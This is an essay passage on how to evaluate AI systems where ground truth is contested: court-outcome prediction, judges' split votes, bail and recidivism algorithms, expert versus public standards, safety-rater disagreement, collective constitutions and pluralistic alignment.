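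The trivial strategy also differs from court to court. For *AppellateGen*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 7,351 appealed Chinese cases, in which the higher court had upheld 89.3 percent of the first rulings. The most accurate AI system correctly predicted whether the ruling would stand in 67 percent of cases. If the test cases had the same mix as the whole collection, always answering "affirm" would have beaten it by 22 percentage points.

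### Why a 5–4 ruling is both certain and contested

Suppose the Supreme Court rules 5–4 for a tenant against a landlord. Nobody doubts that the tenant won, so a forecaster who gave the tenant a 90 percent chance of winning earns a good Brier score of 0.01.

What the law required is much less certain. Four of the nine justices concluded from the same briefs and argument that the landlord should win. If one member of the majority had retired a year earlier, the landlord might have won under the same statutes and precedents. An evaluator who grades an AI's legal judgment against the ruling has to mark it wrong for agreeing with the four dissenters, and by that standard the dissenters were wrong too. The ruling shows what the Court decided, but the disagreement behind it is often about a contested norm, such as how much weight to give a statute's wording when it defeats the statute's purpose.

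A close vote can be easy to predict. Stiglitz's model correctly predicted the winner in eight of the Court's nine 6–3 cases, because many of them followed familiar ideological lines. It was right in only six of the ten 7–2 cases, and the human crowd was right in five. An AI's confidence about the result of a case can therefore be justified even when the justices disagree.

A lopsided vote doesn't settle what the law should be either. In *Minersville School District v. Gobitis* (1940), the Court ruled 8–1 that a public school could expel children who refused on religious grounds to salute the flag. Three years later, in *West Virginia State Board of Education v. Barnette*, it ruled 6–3 that schools could not require the salute. An AI tested in 1941 with *Gobitis* as the answer key would have failed for taking the view that the Court adopted in 1943. The later ruling is also a human judgment,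 so it can't confirm an answer the way an observed outcome could, though most American lawyers today would probably say that it was right.

An evaluator can store the ruling and the vote separately. The ruling is the right answer for an AI that predicts case outcomes. If the AI gives legal opinions, the vote and the dissent show that a well-argued answer for the losing side may deserve credit. The judges' reasons are worth recording too, because judges can agree on who should win but disagree about why, as in the doctrinal paradox.

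### Split votes at the European Court of Human Rights

Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Through the Lens of Split Vote*, used judges' votes to measure how hard a case is. They took about 11,000 cases from the European Court of Human Rights, which often sits in panels of seven, and recorded the vote on each alleged violation of an article of the human rights convention. The judges split on about 7 percent of the 17,604 alleged violations. In roughly 60 percent of the splits on seven-judge panels, only one judge dissented.

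The measure of disagreement was the entropy of the vote:

H = −Σ p × ln(p)

where p is the share of judges on each side. A 7–0 vote has an entropy of 0, a 6–1 vote 0.41, a 5–2 vote 0.60 and a 4–3 vote 0.68.

Xu and colleagues also looked for features associated with larger splits. Average entropy was slightly higher when the accused country ranked high for democracy (0.51 against 0.48), and noticeably higher when the court regarded the applicant as vulnerable (0.62 against 0.50). The second result is less secure than the paper suggests, because the paper reports a p-value of 0.006 but its test statistic of 1.89 would normally correspond to about 0.06.

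They then trained LegalBERT, a small language model for legal text, to predict whether the court found a violation. Its F1 score, which falls when a model misses violations or reports false ones, was 69 for unanimous votes and 54 for split ones. Among the split votes, however, the size of the split had almost no correlation with how difficult the case was for the model (−0.07, not significant).

The model's confidence matched the votes poorly. Xu and colleagues measured the distance between the two as

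distance = ½ × Σ |judges' share − model's probability|

If the judges vote 4–3 for a violation and the model gives a violation a 95 percent probability, the distance is 0.95 − 0.57 = 0.38. The distance averaged 0.25 for unanimous votes and 0.41 for split ones. Training the model on vote shares instead of only the winning side barely changed either average.

Temperature scaling, a common correction that pulls all of a model's probabilities towards the middle, cut the average distance on split votes to 0.28 but raised it to 0.37 on unanimous votes. The correction lowered the model's confidence in every case, which suits divided cases but did not help it distinguish them from unanimous ones. Xu and colleagues therefore don't count the lower figure as an improvement.

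Whether an AI's confidence should match the split in the judges' vote depends on the task. If a forecaster knows that the court will find a violation by 4–3, the right forecast is 100 percent, even though that differs by 0.43 from the share of judges who vote for a violation. But a lawyer who asks how strong an argument is would want to know that the judges are likely to be almost evenly divided. Xu and colleagues' measure fits the lawyer's question, but they did not test large language models, so their results are little guide to how well current systems would answer it.

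### Language models beside federal judges

An AI that decides cases needs a different test. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) repeated an experiment in which 31 US federal judges had decided a simulated appeal in a war crimes case. The case had four versions, which varied in whether the materials portrayed the defendant sympathetically and whether the lower court's decision was consistent with precedent.

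Precedent strongly affected the decisions of OpenAI's GPT-4o, and sympathy for the defendant did not. The judges showed the opposite pattern. Students who had taken part in the same experiment behaved like GPT-4o. Posner and Saran tried various prompts but could not make the model decide more like the judges. With only about eight judges for each version of the case, the experiment can't rule out that precedent had a moderate effect on them.

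Posner described a second experiment in a lecture in April 2026, according to the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* Human judges and AI models had to decide which jurisdiction's law governs a dispute that involves more than one jurisdiction. The judges reached inconsistent results and occasionally got the facts or the law wrong, while the models applied the governing rules consistently and made no mistakes.

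### Is closer adherence to precedent better judging?

Lawyers call judging by strict application of rules "formalism". The usual argument for it is that defendants who did the same thing should be treated equally, however likeable they are. People also need to know in advance how courts will treat them, which they can't if rulings depend on a judge's sympathies. Part of the AI models' advantage in the second experiment doesn't depend on accepting formalism, because misreading a fact is a mistake under any theory of judging.

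Posner is more doubtful. Law students also apply rules rigidly, and Posner asked the audience whether they would want law students as judges. This argument is weak by itself, because students may be unfit to judge for reasons unrelated to how closely they follow rules. It is stronger if experience is what makes judges less rigid. A judge who has watched a rule produce cruel results for thirty years may treat sympathy as a sign that the people who wrote the rule did not foresee the case.

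Posner also argues that AI models learn from published opinions, which give the "official story" of a decision and leave out much of what influenced the judge. A model trained on them might follow precedent more faithfully than any of the judges who wrote them. Defenders of formalism can reply that judges have agreed to be bound by the official story. A judge can say openly that a precedent is bad and try to distinguish it, rather than quietly favouring a sympathetic defendant, so that the next defendant knows where the law stands.

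The experiments alone can't settle this, because the results look the same whether judges depart from precedent out of wisdom or bias. To help separate the two, researchers could list the sympathetic details and ask a second group of judges, who haven't seen the case, which ones should affect the outcome. If most of them endorse the details that swayed the first group, formalism leaves out something the profession values. If most reject those details, the AI was closer to the profession's standard than the first group was.

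Some critics think matching good judges' decisions wouldn't be enough. Afrouzi argues in *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster* that even an AI that accurately predicted a good judge's decisions would reach them through correlations in legal texts, and so could not base them on the kind of reasons a valid ruling needs. On this view, an evaluator who scores only outcomes is testing the wrong thing.

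Posner observes that an AI's stated reasons may not be what produced its decision, but says much the same about judges. On the podcast *Scaling Laws* (Frazier and Cox, 2026), the legal scholar Courtney Cox argues that people also struggle to explain their decisions, especially when they are unsure what they ought to do. Posner still wants people to decide evenly balanced cases, because others can then argue with the person who made the choice.

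An evaluator should therefore use different standards for different questions. Whether somebody filed an appeal on time usually has one right answer. But where the law leaves room for judgment, the evaluator can accept any decision within a reasonable range, much as appeal courts do when they review a trial judge's discretion and the responsible-body rule does for doctors in negligence cases. Experts can then grade the written reasons without knowing who or what wrote them.

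The second kind of test can give a very different result from the first. Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam*, gave three language models the official exam for the Polish body that decides disputes over public contracts. The models got satisfactory scores on the multiple-choice questions, but none passed the judgment-writing part. When the researchers had AI systems grade the judgments, the grades often differed from the official committee's. The models, which included GPT-4.1 and Claude 4 Sonnet, are now old, so newer ones may well pass. The gap between the two parts is still a reason not to infer skill at writing judgments from multiple-choice scores.

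### Questions that divide legal philosophers

Zheng and colleagues' October 2026 study also tested whether AI models can detect where trained readers disagree. Three people with legal training and a background in jurisprudence read the Court's opinion and the dissent in each of the 110 cases. For each opinion, they answered 14 questions about the author's legal philosophy, such as whether the author favoured a law's text or its purpose. Each question offered two opposing views and a third option, "Unknown/Hard to Say".

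Pairs of readers gave the same answer 69 percent of the time, with a kappa of 0.47. They agreed least, at 51 percent, on whether an opinion favoured treating everyone identically or correcting for existing disadvantages. The models agreed with individual readers about as much as the readers agreed with each other. This comparison is fair because each model was matched against one reader at a time, not against a pooled label.

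All ten models chose "hard to say" more often when the three readers had split two to one than when they were unanimous, and most often when all three gave different answers. This looks like a better match than LegalBERT achieved on the European votes, and suggests "hard to say" answers could help flag passages for human review.

Part of the pattern is built into the questionnaire, however. With three options, three readers can give three different answers only if one chooses "hard to say". If an opinion barely touches on a question, a careful reader and a model will both choose that option, whether or not anybody disagrees about philosophy. A cleaner test would compare the models on questions where two readers picked one view and the third picked the opposite view. The questions also concern what an opinion expresses, and a model could describe both sides of a dispute over textualism perfectly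 without having a good basis for choosing between them.

Another part of the study shows how much the "right" answer depends on whose answer the evaluator wants. The researchers gave the models a profile of a justice's legal philosophy, drawn from earlier opinions but without the justice's name, and asked how that justice would answer the legal question in a case. Half of the correct answers were the Court's and half were the dissent's, so a model with no profile could get only 50 percent. With the profiles, the models averaged 62 percent and the best reached 71 percent. Their accuracy rose from 9 to 41 percent for dissenters and fell from 91 to 83 percent for justices who wrote the Court's opinions.

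### Predicting what a defendant will do

Whether a released defendant returns to court is a question of fact, so an evaluator doesn't need an expert to answer it. But the judge's decision determines which outcomes anyone can observe, because if a judge jails a defendant, nobody learns whether that person would have come back. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. Moles that doctors never biopsy create a similar problem, but for jailed defendants no later test can supply the missing outcome.

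Missing outcomes can distort an algorithm's predictions as well as its evaluation. Suppose that judges release young defendants only when a parent comes to the hearing, and that those defendants nearly always return to court. The records include each defendant's age but not whether a parent came. An algorithm trained on the released defendants would rate young defendants as low risk and might recommend releasing all of them, including those the judges had good reason to hold.

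The computer scientist Jon Kleinberg and colleagues found a partial way around this in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), a study of several hundred thousand bail decisions in New York City. Some judges release many more defendants than others, and within a given courthouse and period, defendants are assigned to judges almost at random. Lenient and strict judges therefore see similar defendants, and the lenient judges' records include outcomes for many defendants whom a strict judge would have jailed.

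The method works roughly like this, with invented numbers. Judges A and B each see 100 similar defendants. A releases 90 and B releases 80. An algorithm ranks the 90 people whom A released and picks the ten it considers most likely to miss court, and the researchers count what would have happened if those ten had stayed in jail:

| | Released | Missed court |
|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 90 | 18 |
| Judge B | 80 | 14 |
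| Judge A, with the algorithm's ten also in jail | 80 | 11 |

The third row involves no guessing, because all 90 people were released and their records show whether they came back to court. At the same release rate, the algorithm's choices lead to three fewer missed appearances than B's. This compares B with A and the algorithm combined, though, because A chose the first ten people to jail. The method also can't test an algorithm that would release someone whom even the most lenient judges would jail.

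Kleinberg and colleagues estimated that an algorithm could reduce missed court appearances by up to 24.7 percent without jailing more people, or reduce the number jailed by up to 41.9 percent without more missed appearances. These largest estimates also assume that jailed defendants would have behaved much like released ones with similar records. The comparison based on judges' leniency relies less on that assumption and also favoured the algorithm. Judges released nearly half of the defendants the algorithm ranked in the riskiest 1 percent, and more than half of those released failed to appear.

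Judges might have concerns other than missed appearances. The researchers checked several and found that an algorithm could achieve its gains while reducing violent crime and racial disparities in jailing. They could not check everything a judge might reasonably weigh, such as whether a defendant would lose a job or leave children without care.

### Why two studies of reoffending disagreed

Two other studies compared algorithms with members of the public. In *The accuracy, fairness, and limits of predicting recidivism* (2018), Julia Dressel and Hany Farid examined COMPAS, a commercial tool that some American courts use to predict whether a defendant will commit another crime. They recruited people online, showed them short descriptions of real defendants from Florida, with details such as age, sex, current charge and criminal record, and asked whether each defendant would reoffend within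 two years. Each participant judged 50 defendants and learned after every answer whether it was right.

| Forecaster | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Typical participant | 62.8% |
| COMPAS | 65.2% |
| Majority of 20 participants | 67.0% |

COMPAS was slightly more accurate than one participant but slightly less accurate than a vote of 20 participants, so whether it beats the human baseline depends only on whether their answers are pooled. Dressel and Farid concluded that COMPAS was no more accurate than people with little or no expertise in criminal justice. They also found that a simple formula using only age and number of previous convictions did about as well as COMPAS.

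In *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* (2020), Zhiyuan Lin and colleagues repeated the experiment and got nearly the same result under the same conditions. When they changed the conditions, algorithms did better than people on three other datasets, and the gap was especially large when participants weren't told after each answer whether they were right. Algorithms also did better when the descriptions contained more information about each defendant, which they could combine more effectively than participants could.

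The feedback probably mattered because it taught people how common reoffending was. In Dressel and Farid's data, a little under half of the defendants reoffended, so a guess of about half was close. Arrests for violent crime are much rarer. If 11 percent of defendants will be arrested for a violent crime, a person who assumes 40 percent will raise many false alarms, while an algorithm that always predicts "no" will be right 89 percent of the time. Some of the gap in accuracy may therefore reflect knowledge of the overall rate rather than skill at telling defendants apart. The AUC, which does not depend on the overall rate, would help to separate the two.

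Lin and colleagues' version without feedback is closer to a courtroom, since judges rarely learn promptly what happened to the people they released. But the participants in both studies were members of the public reading a few lines of text, so neither study shows whether an algorithm is better than an experienced judge who sees the defendant in person. Kleinberg and colleagues' results are stronger evidence on that question.

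The recorded outcome is imperfect too. Both studies counted new arrests or charges, which miss crimes that the police never solve and include people who did nothing wrong. If the police patrol one neighbourhood more heavily, its residents will seem more likely to reoffend than people elsewhere who behave the same way, and an algorithm that predicts this difference will score as more accurate.

Even with a perfectly accurate forecast, a judge would still have to decide whether to jail a defendant before trial. Suppose two judges agree that a defendant has a 30 percent chance of missing court. One releases the defendant because seven in ten such people would come to court without being jailed, and the other orders detention because three in ten would not. The defendant's later conduct can help show whether 30 percent was a good estimate, but not how much risk justifies detention.

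## Judging conduct when people disagree about values

The two judges disagree about whether a 30 percent risk that a defendant will miss court justifies jail. Their dispute is about a contested norm, a standard of good conduct that competent people disagree on and that can't be settled by checking how cases turn out. An evaluator scoring an AI's conduct against such a norm has to decide whose standard to use.

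### Two cases that test the definition

Suppose an AI reads a patient's scan for kidney stones and also detects a small lump on a nearby gland. Such lumps are usually harmless. Should the AI's report to the patient mention the lump?

Part of this question is factual. Suppose researchers find that telling 1,000 such patients about the lump and offering them more tests saves 2 lives, causes 10 serious complications and leaves 300 people worried for months. Doctors could accept these numbers and still disagree. One might think patients have a right to know what a scan of their own body showed, while another thinks doctors shouldn't pass on a worry they can't resolve. If a patient who wasn't told later dies of cancer, the lump mattered in that case, but this doesn't show that doctors should tell the other 999.

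In the second case, the three psychiatrists who rated AI responses disagreed about whether a mental health chatbot must keep saying that it is not a professional. More of this dispute may be factual. Researchers could give half of the users a reminder in every reply and the other half a single reminder at the start, then compare how many seek professional help. If the repeated reminders only drove people away, some supporters would presumably give them up. Others would keep them because they think a company owes its users candour whatever the effect, and only this remaining disagreement is over a contested norm.

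An evaluator can try to separate disputes about facts from disputes about values by asking each expert which research result would change their mind. If the experts name one, the evaluator should look for that evidence before treating the dispute as one about values. A law or professional code can also require doctors to act in a certain way, but they may still disagree about whether the rule is good.

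### Should experts set the standard because they know more?

In *Estlund on Epistocracy* (2012), the philosopher Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen sets out an old argument for political rule by experts. Adapted to the lump on the scan, it runs as follows:

1. Some answers to the question of what to tell patients are better than others.
2. Doctors know better than other people which answers those are.
3. Those who know better should set the standard.
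4. Therefore, doctors should set the standard.

The first premise is hard to reject entirely. Almost everyone would agree that a hospital shouldn't hide a lump from a patient to save money, even if someone might say that such judgments are all a matter of taste.

The second premise is partly true. Doctors know more about what such lumps turn into, and many have watched patients receive this kind of news. But how often a test causes complications doesn't determine how many complications are worth one life saved. Experts may also share a blind spot. In a Cato Unbound (2006) exchange about voting, the philosopher David Estlund argued that educated people, as a group, may have other traits that narrow their moral vision. Doctors, for instance, might give more weight to the risk of a lawsuit than their patients would.

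In *Democratic Authority*, Estlund (2007) objects mainly to the third premise. He grants that some people know better than others what a government should do, but calls it the "expert/boss fallacy" to conclude from this that they should rule. "You might be correct," he asks, "but what makes you boss?" A doctor's right to operate comes mainly from the patient's consent, not from the doctor's knowledge. Similarly, if one religion were true, its followers would know best about some important matters, but that wouldn't entitle them to govern everyone else.

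Estlund thinks expertise can justify authority only if everyone with a reasonable point of view could accept the claim to expertise. He doesn't count people who are "crazy or vicious", such as those who believe their race has a right to rule others. This test may be too demanding, since reasonable people can also object to letting a survey or a majority decide.

Defenders of experts reply that the public may lack relevant knowledge. In *The Circularity of General Acceptability?* (Cato Unbound, 2006), the economist Bryan Caplan argued that "because I know best" is a better reason for having power than "because there are more of us". In *On Bosses* (Cato Unbound, 2006), Estlund accepted that majorities boss people too, but said some bosses can be legitimate. According to *Epistocracy and the Anti-Authority Tenet*, the philosopher Jason Brennan goes further and argues that uninformed and irrational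 voters should not be allowed to vote. Ignorance might be a reason to withhold power even if knowledge doesn't entitle anyone to it. For example, people who wrongly believe most lumps are cancer might vote to tell every patient, and other patients would suffer the complications.

This reply shows that whoever sets the standard needs the facts, but not that they need a medical degree. A hospital could have doctors explain the risks to a group of patients, who would then decide how to weigh them. This resembles Estlund's own model, a jury trial. A verdict binds people even when it is wrong, partly because trials are much better than chance at finding out who is guilty. A coin toss would give both sides an equal chance, but few people would think they had to respect the result.

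Estlund's argument also concerns governments, whose authority most people never agreed to. A hospital can often ask patients before a scan whether they want to hear about uncertain findings, and their consent settles much of the question. The hospital still needs a default for patients who arrive unconscious or have no preference.

### Should the public set it?

The argument for following public opinion also has a weak step:

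1. People who live with a rule are entitled to a say in it.
2. A survey can show what they want.
3. If most of them want a rule, evaluators should use it as the standard.
4. Therefore, evaluators should use the rule that wins the survey.

The first premise is attractive, especially for patients, who bear the consequences, but the second is less secure. OpenAI reviewed projects that collected public views on AI and reported that many of the teams found that opinions changed often, even from day to day. The projects also struggled to reach people with poor access to technology. A single survey may therefore record temporary opinions from people who are easy to reach.

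The third premise fails if the majority is prejudiced. Suppose 80 percent of the public thinks hospitals shouldn't tell people with a history of drug use about uncertain findings, because follow-up appointments would be wasted on them. That view would not be a good standard even if the survey measured it perfectly. Evaluators could discard such views, as Estlund does, but then someone has to decide which views are too prejudiced to count. That person would have some of the power the survey was meant to give the public.

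The result also depends on which public the evaluator asks. Suppose 40 percent of Americans and 56 percent of people elsewhere want a chatbot to repeat its reminders. If a third of the participants are American, 50.7 percent of the sample wants repeated reminders. If half are American, the figure is 48 percent and the rule changes. Weighting by population would favour large countries, and weighting by use would favour people who already like the product.

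### How safety ratings vary with the raters

The choice of raters measurably affects judgments of whether an AI's output is safe. For *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) recruited 123 people in the United States, balanced by ethnicity and age group, to rate 350 conversations in which someone had tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe reply. Everyone rated every conversation on 16 questions about harm, bias, misinformation and similar problems. The researchers removed 19 people for careless work, leaving 104. They treated a rater as judging a conversation unsafe if the rater answered "yes" to any question about it.

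A safety specialist had also labelled each conversation, and five others had checked the label. The specialists' label differed from the crowd's majority on 34 percent of conversations. The specialists said "unsafe" and the crowd said "safe" in 30 percent of all conversations, or about 105, and the reverse happened in 4 percent.

These figures don't show that the public cares less about safety, because the specialists also wrote guidelines for raters and may have been applying a company policy that the crowd didn't know as well. A majority label of "safe" can also hide objections from nearly half of the raters.

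*DICES* was also designed to compare groups of raters. *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (2023) analysed these ratings and those from a larger set of conversations, from 252 raters in total in the United States and India. Neither ethnicity nor gender had a clear effect by itself, but some combinations did. East Asian women were an estimated 53.5 percent less likely than White men to call a conversation unsafe, while South Asian women were more likely than White raters to see a problem. Age also mattered, but the paper is inconsistent about whether older or younger people gave more "unsafe" ratings.

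These differences are useful warnings, but they explain little of the disagreement. The statistical model's general factors, which included the batch of conversations each person rated, explained 28.1 percent of the variation. Adding combinations of characteristics raised that to only 29.7 percent. Some groups were also small, with only 24 raters in the "Asian" category.

A newer data set supports the same conclusion. In *Whose View of Safety?*, Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025) had 637 people from 30 combinations of age, gender and ethnicity rate the harmfulness of 1,000 AI-generated images and their prompts. When raters scored how harmful they themselves found an image, the probability that a Black rater gave a higher score than a White rater was 0.57, and the probability that a woman gave a higher score than a man was 0.55. A probability of 0.5 would mean no difference, so a person's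 group only weakly predicts their rating.

Small average differences can still change which images pass. Rastogi and colleagues simulated panels of five raters for the 450 images chosen for possible bias. Panels of Black, Latino or South Asian raters each tended to flag 24 to 28 of those images (about 5 to 6 percent) that panels of everyone else passed.

They also found that raters trained in safety policy often missed biased images that the diverse raters considered harmful. Part of this gap probably comes from how the researchers chose the images. They gave first priority to images that exactly two of five policy raters had called unsafe, and second priority to those that only one had. The policy raters' majority label for each of these images was "safe", so the selection made these raters look more lenient than they would on a random set. Rastogi and colleagues also had no information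 about the policy raters' backgrounds, so they couldn't separate the effect of training from that of life experience.

### Asking the public to write AI rules

Companies have tried to give the public a more direct role. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, asked Americans to help write a "constitution", a list of principles used to train a language model. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) describes the exercise. The 1,002 participants were representative of American adults by age, gender, income and region, but the survey company couldn't balance the sample by race. The researchers also screened out people unfamiliar with generative AI.

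Participants voted on each other's proposals on a website called Polis. They contributed 1,127 statements, which the researchers reduced to 275 by removing duplicates, nonsense, offensive remarks and requests that training on principles couldn't satisfy. To keep a large group from outvoting a smaller one, the researchers divided participants into two groups by their voting patterns and calculated a score for each statement:

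group-aware consensus = share of group A that agrees × share of group B that agrees

Suppose group A contains 80 percent of the participants. If 95 percent of group A and 20 percent of group B agree with a statement, then 80 percent of all participants agree with it, but it scores only 0.95 × 0.20 = 0.19. The cut-off was effectively 0.723, which a statement reaches if about 85 percent of each group agrees with it.

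This method protects groups that vote differently across many questions, but it does less for a small minority scattered across both groups. If 3 percent of each group strongly objects to a rule and everyone else supports it, the rule still scores 0.94. The method also removes most contested norms. If the two groups disagree about repeated disclaimers, no rule about them reaches the cut-off, and the AI's behaviour depends on other principles or on its earlier training.

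About half the ideas in the public's constitution overlapped with those in Anthropic's. The public's version emphasized impartiality and access for people with disabilities more. Huang and colleagues trained one experimental model on each constitution and kept everything else the same. The models did about equally well on tests of mathematics and general knowledge, and the public's model showed less social bias in all nine categories of a standard test. But its answers to political survey questions were 2 to 3 percentage points less similar to those of Americans, whatever their politics. The researchers think this is because the model more often declined to give an opinion. Participants had asked for impartiality, and a model that follows this request won't answer political questions the way they would.

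For *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI had about 1,000 people in 19 countries, all able to read English, each review 5 to 20 prompts on which people might reasonably disagree. They ranked four responses to each prompt and explained their choices. An AI model then ranked the same responses according to the Model Spec, OpenAI's written rules for how its models should behave.

The participants agreed with the AI's rankings about 80 percent of the time. That figure is hard to assess without knowing how often the participants agreed with each other. Another AI model might also have interpreted the rules differently. The largest gaps concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

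OpenAI's researchers and an AI model turned these gaps into proposed changes. The company adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) says the guidelines on political content changed. OpenAI didn't ask the participants whether the proposals matched what they had meant. Its internal review also considered risks that participants couldn't see from single replies, such as the risk that a permissive rule could allow mass political manipulation. The review is a fair example of how experts can catch what a survey misses, but it also left the final decision with the company.

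In January 2026 OpenAI's researchers published more of what the participants had said in *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), a data set of about 15,000 criteria for judging responses to 986 prompts. Some criteria were written in advance and others by the participants, who rated each one from −10 (avoid this) to 10 (do this). One version of the data set keeps conflicting criteria, while a shorter version keeps up to four popular and compatible criteria per prompt. The researchers warn that the shorter version often reflects the dominant views among participants. For a question about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, some participants wanted no religious commentary unless the user asked for it and others wanted an explanation of the Islamic context, but the shorter version includes neither request.

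The researchers tested whether scores based on these criteria predicted how 982 people ranked new responses. Individuals preferred the higher-scoring response a little over 60 percent of the time. As is usual, the pooled ranking was easier to match, and the scores agreed with it on about 75 percent of pairs. The project produced a way to inspect disagreements, but it didn't by itself change any of OpenAI's rules.

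### Three ways for an AI to reflect disagreement

An AI could also try to reflect several standards. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three ways to do this. An "Overton pluralistic" model presents every reasonable answer. A "steerably pluralistic" model faithfully adopts a particular view when asked. A "distributionally pluralistic" model gives each answer as often as a chosen population does.

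The table applies them to the two cases, assuming that 70 percent of doctors would mention the lump and 30 percent of clinicians want a reminder in every reply:

| Form of pluralism | Lump on the scan | Chatbot reminders |
|---|---|---|
| Range of reasonable views | Explains why some doctors would mention the lump and others wouldn't | Explains the arguments for and against reminders |
| Chosen view | Follows the preference that the patient or hospital has stated | Follows the setting that the user or clinic has chosen |
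| Population's distribution | Tells 70 percent of patients, chosen at random | Adds a reminder to 30 percent of replies |

Presenting the range works well when the AI advises a doctor, who can consider both sides before deciding what to tell the patient. It fails when the AI talks to the patient directly, because explaining why some doctors wouldn't mention the lump tells the patient about it. The chatbot has the same problem, because discussing whether it should say that it isn't a professional tells the user that it isn't one.

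Someone also has to decide which views are reasonable. Sorensen and colleagues include answers that large parts of the population support and answers with suggestive but inconclusive evidence. By the first test, the view of the prejudiced 80 percent in the earlier example would qualify unless the developer added a restriction. A list that gives equal space to strong and weak views can also mislead people. Better training won't remove these problems, though it may make it easier to produce answers that cover several views. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes training one small model to do this, whereas an earlier system combined several models and used another to summarise their answers.

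Adopting a chosen view suits the lump case best, because the hospital can ask patients in advance. But it leaves open who should choose if the patient and the hospital disagree, and what to do if the lump suggests an inherited disease that could also affect the patient's children. The chatbot users who most need a reminder may be the first to switch it off. A clinic could lock the setting, but its view would override the user's.

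It is also difficult to check that an AI has really adopted a view. *Whose Alignment?* (2026) tested models on the policies of different organisations and found that, in one domain, models with similar accuracy differed greatly in how well their decision process matched the intended policy. Suppose one hospital tells patients about every lump and another only about those with more than a 1 percent chance of being dangerous. If 95 of 100 test scans show lumps above that threshold, an AI that always tells the patient will match the second hospital's policy 95 percent of the time while ignoring it. The evaluator needs many more scans on which the two policies differ.

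Describing a perspective in a prompt may not be enough to make an AI judge from it. Rastogi and colleagues told a small open model to rate images as a member of a particular demographic group would. The correlation between its ratings and the group's averaged about 0.23, compared with 0.02 without the description. The description clearly helped, but the imitation was still poor, though larger models may do better. An AI may also reduce a group to a stereotype by giving the group's typical answer, since many members will disagree with it.

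Matching the population's distribution is useful for simulating a survey, but it is a strange way to treat patients. Two people with identical lumps would be told different things by chance, which neither camp of doctors would defend. Partial-credit scoring also reflects how opinion divides, but it affects an AI's score, not which patients are told about a lump.

For the chatbot, the result also depends on whether the evaluator counts replies or users. If each reply has an independent 30 percent chance of containing a reminder, about 97 percent of users who receive ten replies will see at least one reminder (1 − 0.7¹⁰). The developer could instead show reminders in every reply to 30 percent of users, but luck would still determine which users saw them. Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of randomness is undesirable when developers need tight control over an AI's behaviour.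 They also note that a general-purpose chatbot has no obvious population to match.

### Written rules as a standard

A hospital or developer can instead write down a rule and score the AI on following it. Anyone affected can read the rule and object to it. The evaluator can also judge whether the AI followed the rule separately from whether the rule is right, two questions that a panel's votes mix together.

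The second question remains open, because publishing a rule doesn't give its author authority. According to *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, the 79-page constitution that Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026 describes the company's intentions for the models' values and behaviour. OpenAI calls its Model Spec an evolving document and lists public feedback among the reasons for changing it. A revision procedure gives critics a way to object, but its value depends on whether their objections can change the rules.

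People also have to interpret the rules. In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026), two people separately reviewed 120 conversations between simulated customers and AI agents for an airline and a shop. The agents could change bookings and orders. The reviewers had the relevant business's written policy in front of them.

The raters agreed on whether the agent had handled the request correctly in 84.2 percent of conversations, but on whether it had followed the policy in only 65 percent. They then met and agreed that an agent had complied if the policy allowed the situation at the end of the conversation, even if the agent had made and corrected mistakes along the way. When they separately judged policy compliance again, their agreement rose to 74.2 percent.

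Even this improvement is smaller than it looks, because both reviewers now said "compliant" more often and so would have agreed more often by chance. The figures imply that chance alone would have produced about 63 percent agreement after the meeting. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance, was only 0.306. The reviewers had to settle the remaining disputes by discussing the evidence. They worked for the same organisation, and one of them was Im, so strangers might have agreed even less.

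Giving the policy to an AI judge, GPT-4.1 mini, didn't help it match the reviewers' final decisions on policy compliance. It matched them an estimated 67.2 percent of the time without the policy and 67.1 percent with it. Always answering "compliant" would have scored 68.8 percent. Stronger models may interpret policies better, but they still can't determine whether a corrected mistake counts as a violation if the policy doesn't cover that case.

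Clinicians can agree fairly well when they have training and a detailed rubric, as they did when testing VERA-MH, the benchmark for chatbot responses to suicide risk. A hospital could similarly test a draft of its rule for uncertain findings by having several clinicians apply it separately to 50 old scans before anyone uses it to judge an AI. If the draft says to report "significant" lumps and the clinicians disagree about what that means, the hospital can replace the word with a size or a level of risk. If they agree about what the rule requires but some think it is wrong, clearer wording won't help, and the hospital should take the disagreement to the people with authority to change the rule, including patient representatives.
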